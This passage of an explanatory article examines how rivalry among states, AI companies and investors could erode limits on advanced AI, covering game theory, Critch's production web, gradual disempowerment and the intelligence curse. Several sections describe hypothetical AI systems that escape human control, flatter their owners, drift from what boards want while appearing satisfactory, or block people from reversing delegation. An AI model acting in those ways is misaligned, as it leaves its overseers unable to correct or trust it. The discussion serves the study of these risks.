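# Competition among states and investors, and the loss of limits on advanced AI

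## What is the scenario, and how does it differ from other AI catastrophes?

The loss of limits through competition is one of several ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. In this scenario, rival governments, AI companies and their investors fail to set or keep rules on the technology because each fears falling behind. Developers then build whatever helps their side compete, and put what the public needs from AI second. This could happen even if nobody wants it and most of the people involved would prefer a slower, safer course.

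A limit is a rule on what AI may do, how developers may build it or how fast they may go. It can be part of a law, a treaty or a company's own policy, and some writers call it a boundary or a red line. Examples would include a ban on weapons that choose their own targets and a company's promise to test every model for a month before release.

Governments are part of this scenario because they fear other governments. Scholars of international relations say the great powers live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can make and enforce laws for them. In *AI Governance*, a chapter in a 2022 Oxford handbook, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains the resulting security dilemma, in which a state that builds up its forces to feel safe makes its rivals feel less safe. Companies fear that a competitor will release a stronger model first and take their customers. Capital owners are the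 founders, shareholders, funds and lenders who own or finance AI companies and the assets AI runs on. They can push a company to move faster by threatening to put their money elsewhere. For all these actors, competitive pressure is the loss of money, market share or security that they expect if they keep a limit their rivals do not keep.

The fears also reinforce one another. Dafoe cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If asked about breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that a break-up would undermine a "key asset for America" and "strengthen Chinese companies". His argument was about monopoly, but an AI company that dislikes a limit could likewise appeal to its government's fear of a foreign rival.

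### How it differs from a takeover or a coup

The best-known AI catastrophe scenario is a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend. A very capable system pursues an objective that conflicts with human interests, and gains control of resources and decisions because control helps it achieve that objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates this path from harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competitive deployment, and argues that these paths need not share causes or safeguards. In the competitive case, alignment can be perfect. Every military system obeys its general and every trading system obeys its fund, but the danger comes from what the generals and funds have reason to order.

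A deliberate coup is also different, because a politician, an officer or the head of a company uses obedient AI to take over a state. Someone plans it, so the obvious defence is to find that person, deny them the means and punish the attempt.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether the danger would go away if one agent acted differently. Misuse can often be prevented by denying a malicious person access, and a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. A risk is structural when the danger would stay about the same even if any one agent changed course. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to bring on a war that many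 of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so their part in the war was neither an accident nor misuse.

The test's result is more often a matter of degree than a yes or no. If one of ten evenly matched AI companies closed out of conscience, its customers would move to the other nine, but a company with a two-year lead could make a big difference by slowing down. Real cases also mix bad motives, incompetence and bad incentives, and a single label tends to hide the mixture.

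The catastrophes are also not mutually exclusive. In an earlier essay, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) pointed out that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety, which makes it harder to build a very powerful system that stays under control. A race could therefore end in a takeover. It could also leave one group so far ahead that a coup becomes possible, or concentrate power without a coup, leaving a small group in control of AI and most other people without influence.

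The scenario differs in timing, which matters for policy. Competition can do its damage over decades, whereas a takeover or a coup happens at an identifiable time. In accounts of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. In the "production web", an imagined economy of automated companies slips out of human control. Dafoe suggests that people may find a gradual harm easier to observe and agree about than a sudden one, but may also fail to give it enough attention until the change is entrenched.

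### Three ways for a limit to fail

Competitors may never set a limit on advanced AI, may set one but not enforce it, or may keep one for a time and then give it up.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that a shared norm or institution needs a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them and political means to punish whoever crosses them. Without a common definition or agreed lines, no limit is set. Without monitoring or credible punishment, a limit exists only on paper, and each party may suspect that the others ignore it. A sound limit can also be abandoned, as when a company sets a sensible limit and observes it honestly, then drops it because a competitor with no such limit is winning.

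The same article contains a small case of abandonment. In early 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that better engineers might have helped, but those engineers would have faced the same incentives.

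The three failures are not equally good evidence of competitive pressure. A company that drops a rule and cites its competitors as the reason has nearly admitted that competition was the cause, though it may be making a convenient excuse. A missing law is much harder to interpret, because legislators may have feared a foreign rival, thought the law unnecessary, or not understood the technology. Within a single country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence, a real failure of governance that rivalry need not have caused. Between countries the problem is worse, because even a competent regulator would have no legitimate authority above the states to back it.

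### Why rivals may loosen limits they would rather keep

A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a rule requiring a month of safety testing before release. Each can keep this limit or loosen it. Each cell in the table shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

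| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the limit | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A loosens it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 points by keeping it and 4 by loosening it. If B loosens, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 by loosening. Loosening gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both loosen and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. Promising to keep the limit doesn't help because it doesn't change these scores, but a penalty of more than one point for loosening would make keeping the limit the better choice in every case. This is why so many proposals call for a common limit that binds all competitors at once, so that none of them loses its place by keeping it.

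In the second table, a developer gains less by loosening its limits while others keep theirs. This might be because a reckless release would frighten customers away from the whole industry, or because the developer itself fears an accident.

| Assurance game | B keeps the limit | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A loosens it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by keeping the limit if B keeps it (3 against 2) and by loosening it if B loosens it (1 against 0), so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping the limit. Keeping is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and loosening is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so keeping is better when *p* is above one half. Two developers who both want the limit can still end up with 1 each if each thinks the other is more likely than not to loosen it. To avoid this,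 they need verification, some means of checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, but they don't need a penalty for breaking it.

The two games can look identical from outside, because in either one both developers may have loosened their limits and complain that they had no choice. An executive who says "we would stop if the others did" is describing the assurance game if he means it. If he would carry on after the others had stopped, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors without the power to punish will not change what he does. Much of the disagreement about AI competition is about which game is closer to the truth.

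Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) illustrates this kind of trap with a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 when all of them install one. Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and start to copy him. Once 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone filtered, and those who still filter earn $300. The farmers agree on a pact to use filters, but one man stays out of it and earns $999, and others begin to switch their filters off again.

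Steve bears $1 of the cost of his waste, and his neighbours bear $999. Their share is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. This leads to a race to the bottom, in which each actor loosens its standards because rivals have loosened theirs.

The blog Nintil replied that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are wholly selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. This looks doubtful in the fish-farm example, at least if 95% selfish means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter, so he would leave it on only if he valued his neighbours' dollars at about 30 cents each. But the objection gets stronger as the harm grows. A person who values other people's dollars at five cents will hold back if they believe the damage to others would be more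 than twenty times their own gain, and a serious AI accident could easily do that much damage.

Competition can encourage safety when customers are willing to pay for it. Parents pay extra for a safe child seat, for example, so manufacturers compete to sell them one. The argument that competition erodes safety applies to protections customers don't pay for, especially protection for strangers and protection against dangers that seem remote. It can also apply to a developer's own safety, if the prize is big enough for the developer to accept the risk.

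### Where the idea comes from

The general form of this scenario predates the present AI industry. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but eliminates the kinds of being that people care about. He argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

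Alexander's post, ten years later, gave the idea its popular name, Moloch, after an ancient god who is the villain of a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses Moloch to stand for a system that everyone hates and everyone keeps going, and says explicitly that no such agent exists. One of his examples builds on Bostrom's passing remark about a dystopia without a dictator. Every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all must unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Alexander lists this trap alongside the lake, but the incentives differ. A citizen who knew that all the others would stop would gladly stop too, as in the assurance game, whereas Steve would switch off his filter even if he knew that everyone else would keep theirs on.

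Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought the argument into AI policy in 2019 with their account of structural risk, and Dafoe broadened it a year later under the name "value erosion". People already accepted that developers in a race may trade safety for performance. Dafoe argued that they may also trade away anything else of value that makes them less competitive, and that in the long run the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that survive could lock in bad values. The argument applies to a world of many AI systems, or to AI as a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, and doesn't require a single superintelligent machine. He compares this to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change without any one person being to blame.

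His present-day examples, which include privacy and relative equality, are weaker than his argument. Consumers voluntarily gave up much of their privacy for cheaper services, and governments took more of it without any market pressure.

The usual objection to value erosion is that technology and competition are old, and people have on the whole become richer and freer. Dafoe answers that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions such as the adoption of farming, and that the gains since industrialisation may have happened because states and employers needed educated, willing workers. AI could remove that need. This explanation of the last two centuries' gains is a conjecture, and Dafoe's answer depends on it.

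The name has since appeared in experimental work. In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou published "Moloch's Bargain", a paper on language models that compete for audiences, according to Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*.

### The argument in four links

Put in order, the case for expecting a catastrophe of this kind has four links:

1. Loosening a limit brings an advantage to the actor who loosens it.
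2. Rivals follow.
3. Nobody imposes a common rule.
4. The loosened limits cause lasting harm.

The sequence can start even if the advantage is not real. A government that believes it is in a decisive race will act as if it were in one, and it may learn only afterwards that the limit had put it at very little disadvantage. Whether the advantage is real still matters, because evidence can correct a mistaken belief.

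Dafoe argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a new technology only creates an option, and that military and economic competition forces people to take it. Many groups may ignore the technology, he said, but once one group gains an edge from it, the rest must adopt it or lose resources to that group. This argument leaves out rivals who judge the step too dangerous to copy and rivals who are too far behind for copying to help. Either might keep a limit that a close competitor would drop.

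A shared rule can stop the process even when loosening limits brings an advantage and rivals are ready to follow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as cases in which governments held off the dangerous effects of a technology, at least for a while.

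The claim that the harm would last needs its own argument, because many races to the bottom end in a scandal, a new law and a recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, so handing decisions to machines is not enough if people can still take them back. If, for illustration, each of four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Someone can therefore find every step more likely than not and still think the catastrophe improbable, though others may consider 24% far too high a risk to run.

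## Can competition take an economy out of its owners' hands?

In Alexander's story of the lake, competition wipes out the farmers' profits, but they still own their farms. Some writers think AI could take competition so far that an economy keeps growing while nobody, including its shareholders, really controls what it produces. Critics accept that AI could leave most people without economic power, but doubt that the owners would lose theirs. This matters because capital owners have a selfish reason to support a common rule if competition would eventually ruin them too, but not if it would only make them richer.

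### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines an economy he calls the production web. It begins when several technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's cash flow, work processes and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also direct their staff, and some firms even replace their chief executive with it. Firms that hold back lose business to competitors, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

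The automated firms then find they deal best with one another, because they negotiate faster than human managers and can handle more deals at once. Soon a group of them needs nothing from outside companies. The group covers materials, construction, property and utilities, and includes robotic factories that can make almost anything. One firm develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

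Up to this point most people are pleased, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators have more trouble, because the firms abandon banks as too slow and pay one another in digital currencies, leaving auditors no paper trail. Courts can't help much either. Antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard, under which a company's conduct is judged by whether it hurts consumers, for example through higher prices, and these companies sell at very low prices.

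In one version of the story, governments do respond, by requiring the firms and their banks to report in detail on their spending and how it will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their output and exports boom. This starts a race to the bottom, in which countries with strict rules must relax them too or lose their importance. When citizens ask for the firms to be shut down, their governments find that this would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. The firms no longer need to keep people happy, and eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

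In comments on his post, Critch's personal guess was at least a 10% chance that two or more competing cultures would loosen their control of AI this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single system. A reviewer on the forum objected that the scenario assumes an efficient economy, in which a large part of industry always makes the most profitable change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to being handled by machines. These obstacles would slow the process, but they would stop it only if inefficient firms could survive indefinitely, perhaps through legal protection.

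### Does it matter who takes which step?

Critch describes four versions of the scenario, with different actors in the main roles. AI replaces managers before engineers in one version and after them in another. In a third, the banks automate to keep the firms as customers. The fastest version begins with software that makes business deals on its own in a new digital currency, and people lose control of it in the second year.

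He calls a process like this robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends to reach the same result whichever actors carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

In Critch's account, competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop, keeping the economy on its course by correcting departures from it. If one bank refuses to automate, for instance, the firms can move to a bank that will. Aligning or closing a single company would therefore not avert the outcome. Critch instead recommends reducing the pressure on all companies and building better ways for them to cooperate. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the control loop makes the danger structural.

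Critch wrote much the same ending for all four versions, so they don't count as four separate pieces of evidence. His claim also depends on substitutes being available. A firm can replace one bank with another fairly easily. But if only a couple of companies could make the chips that the whole economy ran on, a refusal by either might hold everything up, and who took which step would then matter a great deal.

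### Institutions that stop needing people

The production web drifts away from human interests, but the story doesn't explain why earlier economies stayed as close to those interests as they did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. People steer their institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But companies, governments and cultures have also had to look after people because they couldn't function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has been without it. As AI takes over the work, the dependence disappears, and votes and purchases also lose some of their influence.

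AI replaces workers and then the people who decide what companies buy, build and invest in. As wages shrink, ordinary customers account for a smaller share of spending and have less influence over what companies make. This can happen without any company intending it, because each hands over a task when a machine does it better or more cheaply, and a company that keeps a person in the job on principle has higher costs than its rivals. People who own no capital would feel the change first, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could eventually disempower humanity as a whole.

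Their cultural argument is that the most self-destructive ideas tended to die out in the past, because groups whose beliefs made their members sick, idle or childless lost ground to other groups. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt an ideology hostile to human survival and still have a thriving economy. AI systems would also produce much of what people read, watch and talk to, and could exploit psychological weaknesses on a scale that human writers and advertisers can't match.

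States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that can raise its revenue from automated companies and run its departments with AI has less reason to care what its citizens think. Politicians may still make decisions in name while relying on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The state could become very efficient yet give people hardly any way to take part in it.

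The three changes can reinforce one another. If automated companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, the government has a strong reason to give them the rules they ask for, and looser rules help them automate further. Meanwhile, AI-generated media may get people used to the idea that machines should run things, so fewer voters object. It then becomes harder to correct the economy through politics, or politics through public opinion.

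It is less clear why the links between the economy, culture and politics should only weaken human control. The three already depend on one another today, and on the whole they have kept people in charge. A rich public can pay for media it likes and vote for governments that protect its wealth. For a downward spiral to start, people must lose so much control over at least one of the three that their influence over the other two can't restore it. This is most likely to start in the economy, since competition acts on it most directly.

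### How quickly would a careful competitor fall behind?

Imagine two economic blocs of equal size. The careful bloc keeps people reviewing important decisions and grows 10% a year, which is already much faster than rich countries grow today. The other bloc drops the review and grows at a faster rate, *g*. After *t* years, the careful bloc's share of the total is

1.1ᵗ ÷ (1.1ᵗ + (1 + *g*)ᵗ).

If the faster bloc grows 12% a year, after 30 years it is 30 times its original size and the careful bloc is 17.4 times its original size. The careful bloc's share falls from 50% to about 37%. If the faster bloc grows 20% a year, it becomes 237 times its original size, and the careful bloc's share falls to about 7%.

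| Growth without review | Careful bloc's share after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 47% |
| 12% | 46% | 37% |
| 15% | 39% | 21% |
| 20% | 30% | 7% |

The size of the advantage determines whether caution merely inconveniences competitors or makes them slowly lose. The participants in this dispute have only guessed at that size.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued with Critch in the discussion of the production web, thinks the advantage is tiny. He reasoned that looking after people would take up a small part of a very rich economy, and the rest could go into growth. He estimated that an owner who saves 95% of income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose about half of their share of the world economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is nearer a third. For the two blocs,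 the same gap would mean growth of 10% against about 10.4%, close to the top row of the table.

But people also take time to make decisions, and this delay could matter more as AI gets faster. Suppose a company needs 20 days of work to develop a product and one day for people to review it. Dropping the review lets it develop products 5% faster. If AI then cuts the work to two days and the review still takes one, dropping the review makes the company 50% faster. If growth rose in the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, the careful bloc, growing at 10%, would be competing with a bloc growing at 10.5% in the first case and 15% in the second. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has similarly argued that once software can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for real people to decide will not last.

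Neither estimate accounts for the disasters that the review is meant to prevent. If the bloc that grows 12% a year suffers one disaster that halves its economy, it ends the 30 years smaller than its careful rival, which then has 54% of the total. A bloc that grows 20% a year would still be far ahead after the same disaster. The careful bloc can also copy its rival's inventions, which would narrow the gap in growth.

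Even a 7% share would leave the careful bloc 17 times richer than at the start. Its people could live very well as long as the larger bloc left them alone. Christiano therefore thought harm would come mainly through war between the blocs or the failure of property rights, and that anyone worried about such a contest should think about the treaties needed to prevent it.

### The case that owners stay in control

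Christiano worries about handing work to AI. On AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI safety, he said that a society that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees would have no other way to get it done, and that the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. But he denied that competition alone would bring this about through the production web.

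Christiano pointed out that an aligned firm would also automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, and would then pass the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition may force the firm to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine how the owners eventually use their wealth. If the firms in Critch's story stop benefiting their shareholders, or use up the oxygen they breathe, then the firms' AI is not doing what the owners want. Christiano also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. He thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

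Another participant noted that companies already fail their shareholders in some ways, because a high share price doesn't guarantee shareholders a good life. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its investors live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. This weakens the claim that firms serve their owners today. But investors would presumably notice if they were losing clean air and water, and a board they had elected could order a change.

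Tom Davidson sets out the fullest version of the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that they will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital, which people own. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheaply made copies may push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, a government can tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

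A commenter objected that the argument about pay would also imply that no company can ever grow, since companies face competition too. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and become hard to displace. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably stay somewhat above the minimum. The argument would then rely more on the tax, which depends on a government that is still willing to collect it for the public.

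He answers the cultural argument by arguing that people with money decide what sells. AI systems may make most films and articles, but they will make the ones that people pay for. He expects that people who use AI to flourish will gain wealth and status, and that others will copy them.

Davidson thinks the claim is weakest for the people at the top. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the countries that matter most, and he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. They don't want to lose it, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with one another. If developers have solved alignment, these leaders can also ask truthful AI advisers what will happen if they carry on.

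They would also meet repeatedly, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, two parties that keep a limit earn 3 points each in every round. One that loosens its limit earns 4 once, then 2 in every later round if the other responds by loosening permanently. A party therefore does better to keep the limit if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This reasoning fails if a single round can settle the contest for good, because the loser then has no chance to retaliate.

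Davidson still thinks competition could easily lead to power concentration, in which most people lose their influence and a small group of capital owners, executives and officials ends up in charge, without anyone having planned a coup. He guesses that a world where alignment is solved but everybody loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He would also put off much of the work on preventing everybody from losing power, because the problem would develop slowly, giving people time to study it as it happens and to use better AI against it.

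Zvi Mowshowitz takes almost the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats the loss of human control as the default, even if AI is aligned to its user and developer, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power. Christiano's question applies here too. An aligned AI still works for its owner after the owner gives it more power, so something else has to go wrong before the owner loses out.

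### What could come between owners and their AI?

Critch replied to Christiano that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake in a million decisions. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it has understood what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI warns that it will serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they can't reach an agreement, and antitrust law may forbid one.

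Christiano considers an AI that keeps a board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants a clear case of misalignment. He would work on fixing that directly, while Critch would work on agreements between the boards. Much of their disagreement is over what the word "misalignment" covers. They were closer on whether companies would use such an AI anyway. Christiano conceded that customers may be reasonably happy with systems that only appear to do a good job, so the market may not push developers to a safe level of alignment.

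Jan Kulveit raised a related problem in his reply to Davidson. An AI bought by a company or ministry will probably serve the institution rather than its leader, and leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. A chief executive who stops pursuing growth, for example, is soon replaced. If a government's AI systems serve the state itself, people may end up approving decisions that they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship, which the rest of the state and the public would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of control and change the AI's instructions. Some surely would, but an official with the authority to do so would also have a great deal of personal power, which is the concentration of power that Davidson fears.

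Kulveit compared future owners to British monarchs. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but monarchs once had a large say in how much was collected and how it was spent, and now have almost none. In an interview about the paper, his co-author David Duvenaud added the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

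Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with kings, which is that English kings did not lose their power smoothly and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders. The aristocrats are a better parallel. They lost their place without anyone having to confiscate their estates, because other people got rich faster. But those people had interests of their own, whereas an aligned AI would be investing on the aristocrat's behalf.

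Kulveit also doubted that money protects people from bad ideas, because culture shapes what consumers want. He pointed out that anonymous social media accounts, whose owners live on small payments for their posts, influence the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But ownership helps only if the owners care about more than audience size, and many people who run websites today are content to publish clickbait.

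Krueger replied that even if developers knew how to build an aligned AI, verifying that a particular system was aligned would be expensive. A cautious owner would wait for the tests, while a rival would decide that the same system seemed fine and use it. He imagined an honest AI that offers to build a successor that could beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A struggling owner might well accept. After seven such offers had been accepted, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%.

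Krueger reduced the argument to a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing but requires that its human members be certain to stay in charge. The more powerful team survives. Krueger predicted that Team A would win and that its human members would no longer be running it.

A critic answered that the result comes from the way Krueger set up the contest, because the members of B could ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible. An aligned AI would then compete as hard as A's, use a tiny part of its resources to keep the members alive and safe, and let them decide how to use whatever it gained, so B would have a nearly even chance of winning.

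The critic also worked out a case in which alignment is not yet solved. B's lead over A could be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, with every value equally likely. B spends a month on safety, which has a 50% chance of working. It still finishes first if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning with its people in control is one in six. That is a large loss for a month of caution, but B bears it only once, and the critic thinks the result would be a failure of alignment rather than a gradual loss of influence.

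The careful bloc's share of the economy depends on whether safety reduces its growth once or every year. If it loses a single year of growth at the start and both blocs then grow at 10%, its share stays at about 48%. The steady decline in the table occurs only if the loss recurs every year. Davidson gives a reason to expect a one-time loss. Millions of AI researchers working at more than 100 times human speed could improve alignment while the rest of the economy was still adapting, and better-aligned systems would then do better alignment research. Krueger expects each new generation of AI to need its own expensive tests, which would make the loss recur.

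Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own position. He imagined about 20 frontier developers and several competing blocs, with hundreds of smaller companies selling products built on the developers' models. In this scenario, the AI systems don't seek power, but they give their owners a little of what they want and spend most resources on worthless ends. People prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them the truth, and many come to believe that machines deserve to inherit the world. Nobody is desperate to stop the process because they don't expect to die soon.

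In this scenario, even leaders who want an agreement can't verify one. To check that another country's AI will keep its promises, an inspecting AI would need to see that system's code and training data. The other country refuses because the inspector might pass on what it learns. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It depends on AI that stays somewhat misaligned, and he suspects that most such systems would become either much better or much worse.

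### Would people let it happen?

Nearly everyone in this debate treats the public as passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this the main flaw of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios. He argues that their feedback loops all make matters worse, with nothing to counteract them. In these scenarios, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, although past technologies have provoked plenty of conflict. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

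People also act on what they expect. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, a public that expects AI to take away its influence may organise, vote or strike long before AI can take that influence away. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. After such a break, trends that look smooth on paper could split, stop or reverse.

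This is a good reason to distrust any calculation that assumes a constant rate for 30 years, including the one with the two blocs. Citizens of the faster bloc might bring back human review after a scandal, for example. The objection is weaker against Critch's story, in which the public does demand a shutdown, but too late for the government to carry it out. Opposition could also make a contest worse. If a protest movement slowed only one bloc, that bloc would fall behind, and its leaders might cite this as a reason to stop listening to their citizens. Jedlička's list also includes a mechanism that doesn't work against disempowerment, lock-in, in which early choices become too hard to undo.

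### What each side has to assume

Those who think owners will lose control have to show that a gap will persist between what the AI does and what its owners would want if they understood the situation. The gap can be small, but closing it must put an owner at enough of a disadvantage, year after year, that a competitor who ignores it keeps gaining. The owners must also fail to notice the gap in time or fail to agree on a remedy. Competition explains why people would use a flawed system, but something else has to explain why the system is flawed.

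Davidson's and Christiano's arguments both depend on alignment good enough to serve an owner's long-term interests as well as the next quarter's results. Davidson's also depends on developers offering AI that tells powerful people unwelcome things, and on those people listening. One commenter doubted that they would listen, and asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. A leader might also take a bargain Krueger described, in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI does as it likes afterwards. An AI that helped him do this would be following his wishes, so better alignment would not prevent it.

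The optimistic case also relies on the state, because shares and bank accounts have value only while courts and police enforce the owners' claims. Owners in a fully automated economy could not go back to work if they lost their assets, as workers can today, so they would depend completely on a government that no longer needed their labour.

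## What happens to people whose work neither states nor owners need?

If Davidson and Christiano are right, shareholders and officials will keep control of the AI that replaces other people's work. Power would then be concentrated in that group, and most people would lose the influence over companies and governments that their work gives them today. Citizens of democracies could still vote, but nobody knows how much influence votes alone would give them.

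### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. A software company that needs scarce engineers will offer them free meals and laundry service.

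AI that could do most jobs would remove the financial reason for states to invest in people. Drago and Laine expect large firms to automate from the bottom up. A firm first hires fewer juniors, which saves money without sacking anyone. It then uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off its remaining juniors, and as AI improves it cuts middle managers and then senior ones. Competition forces reluctant firms to follow, as in the production web. Governments eventually collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but a school no longer pays for itself by producing taxpayers.

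The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil can neglect its people and still collect revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where rich countries get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the countries of the OECD, a mostly rich group. By comparison, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%.

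Some people think AI could be a worse curse than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and it has to plan for the day the oil runs out. Competition also discourages states from supporting people without work, because a country that taxes its AI companies to do so may fall behind one that lets the companies keep the money.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar path in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), but gives rivalry a bigger part in it. In his scenario, governments that fear foreign competitors and badly need growth give AI companies their own, looser rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and governments then draw them into the security state. Elites who no longer depend on workers have no reason to support public education or a universal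 basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome, whereas Drago and Laine call it the default.

### How oil-rich countries treat their people

Drago and Laine give as one example the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The country is a poor test of the theory because those minerals are still in the ground and its long history of war would have kept it poor anyway.

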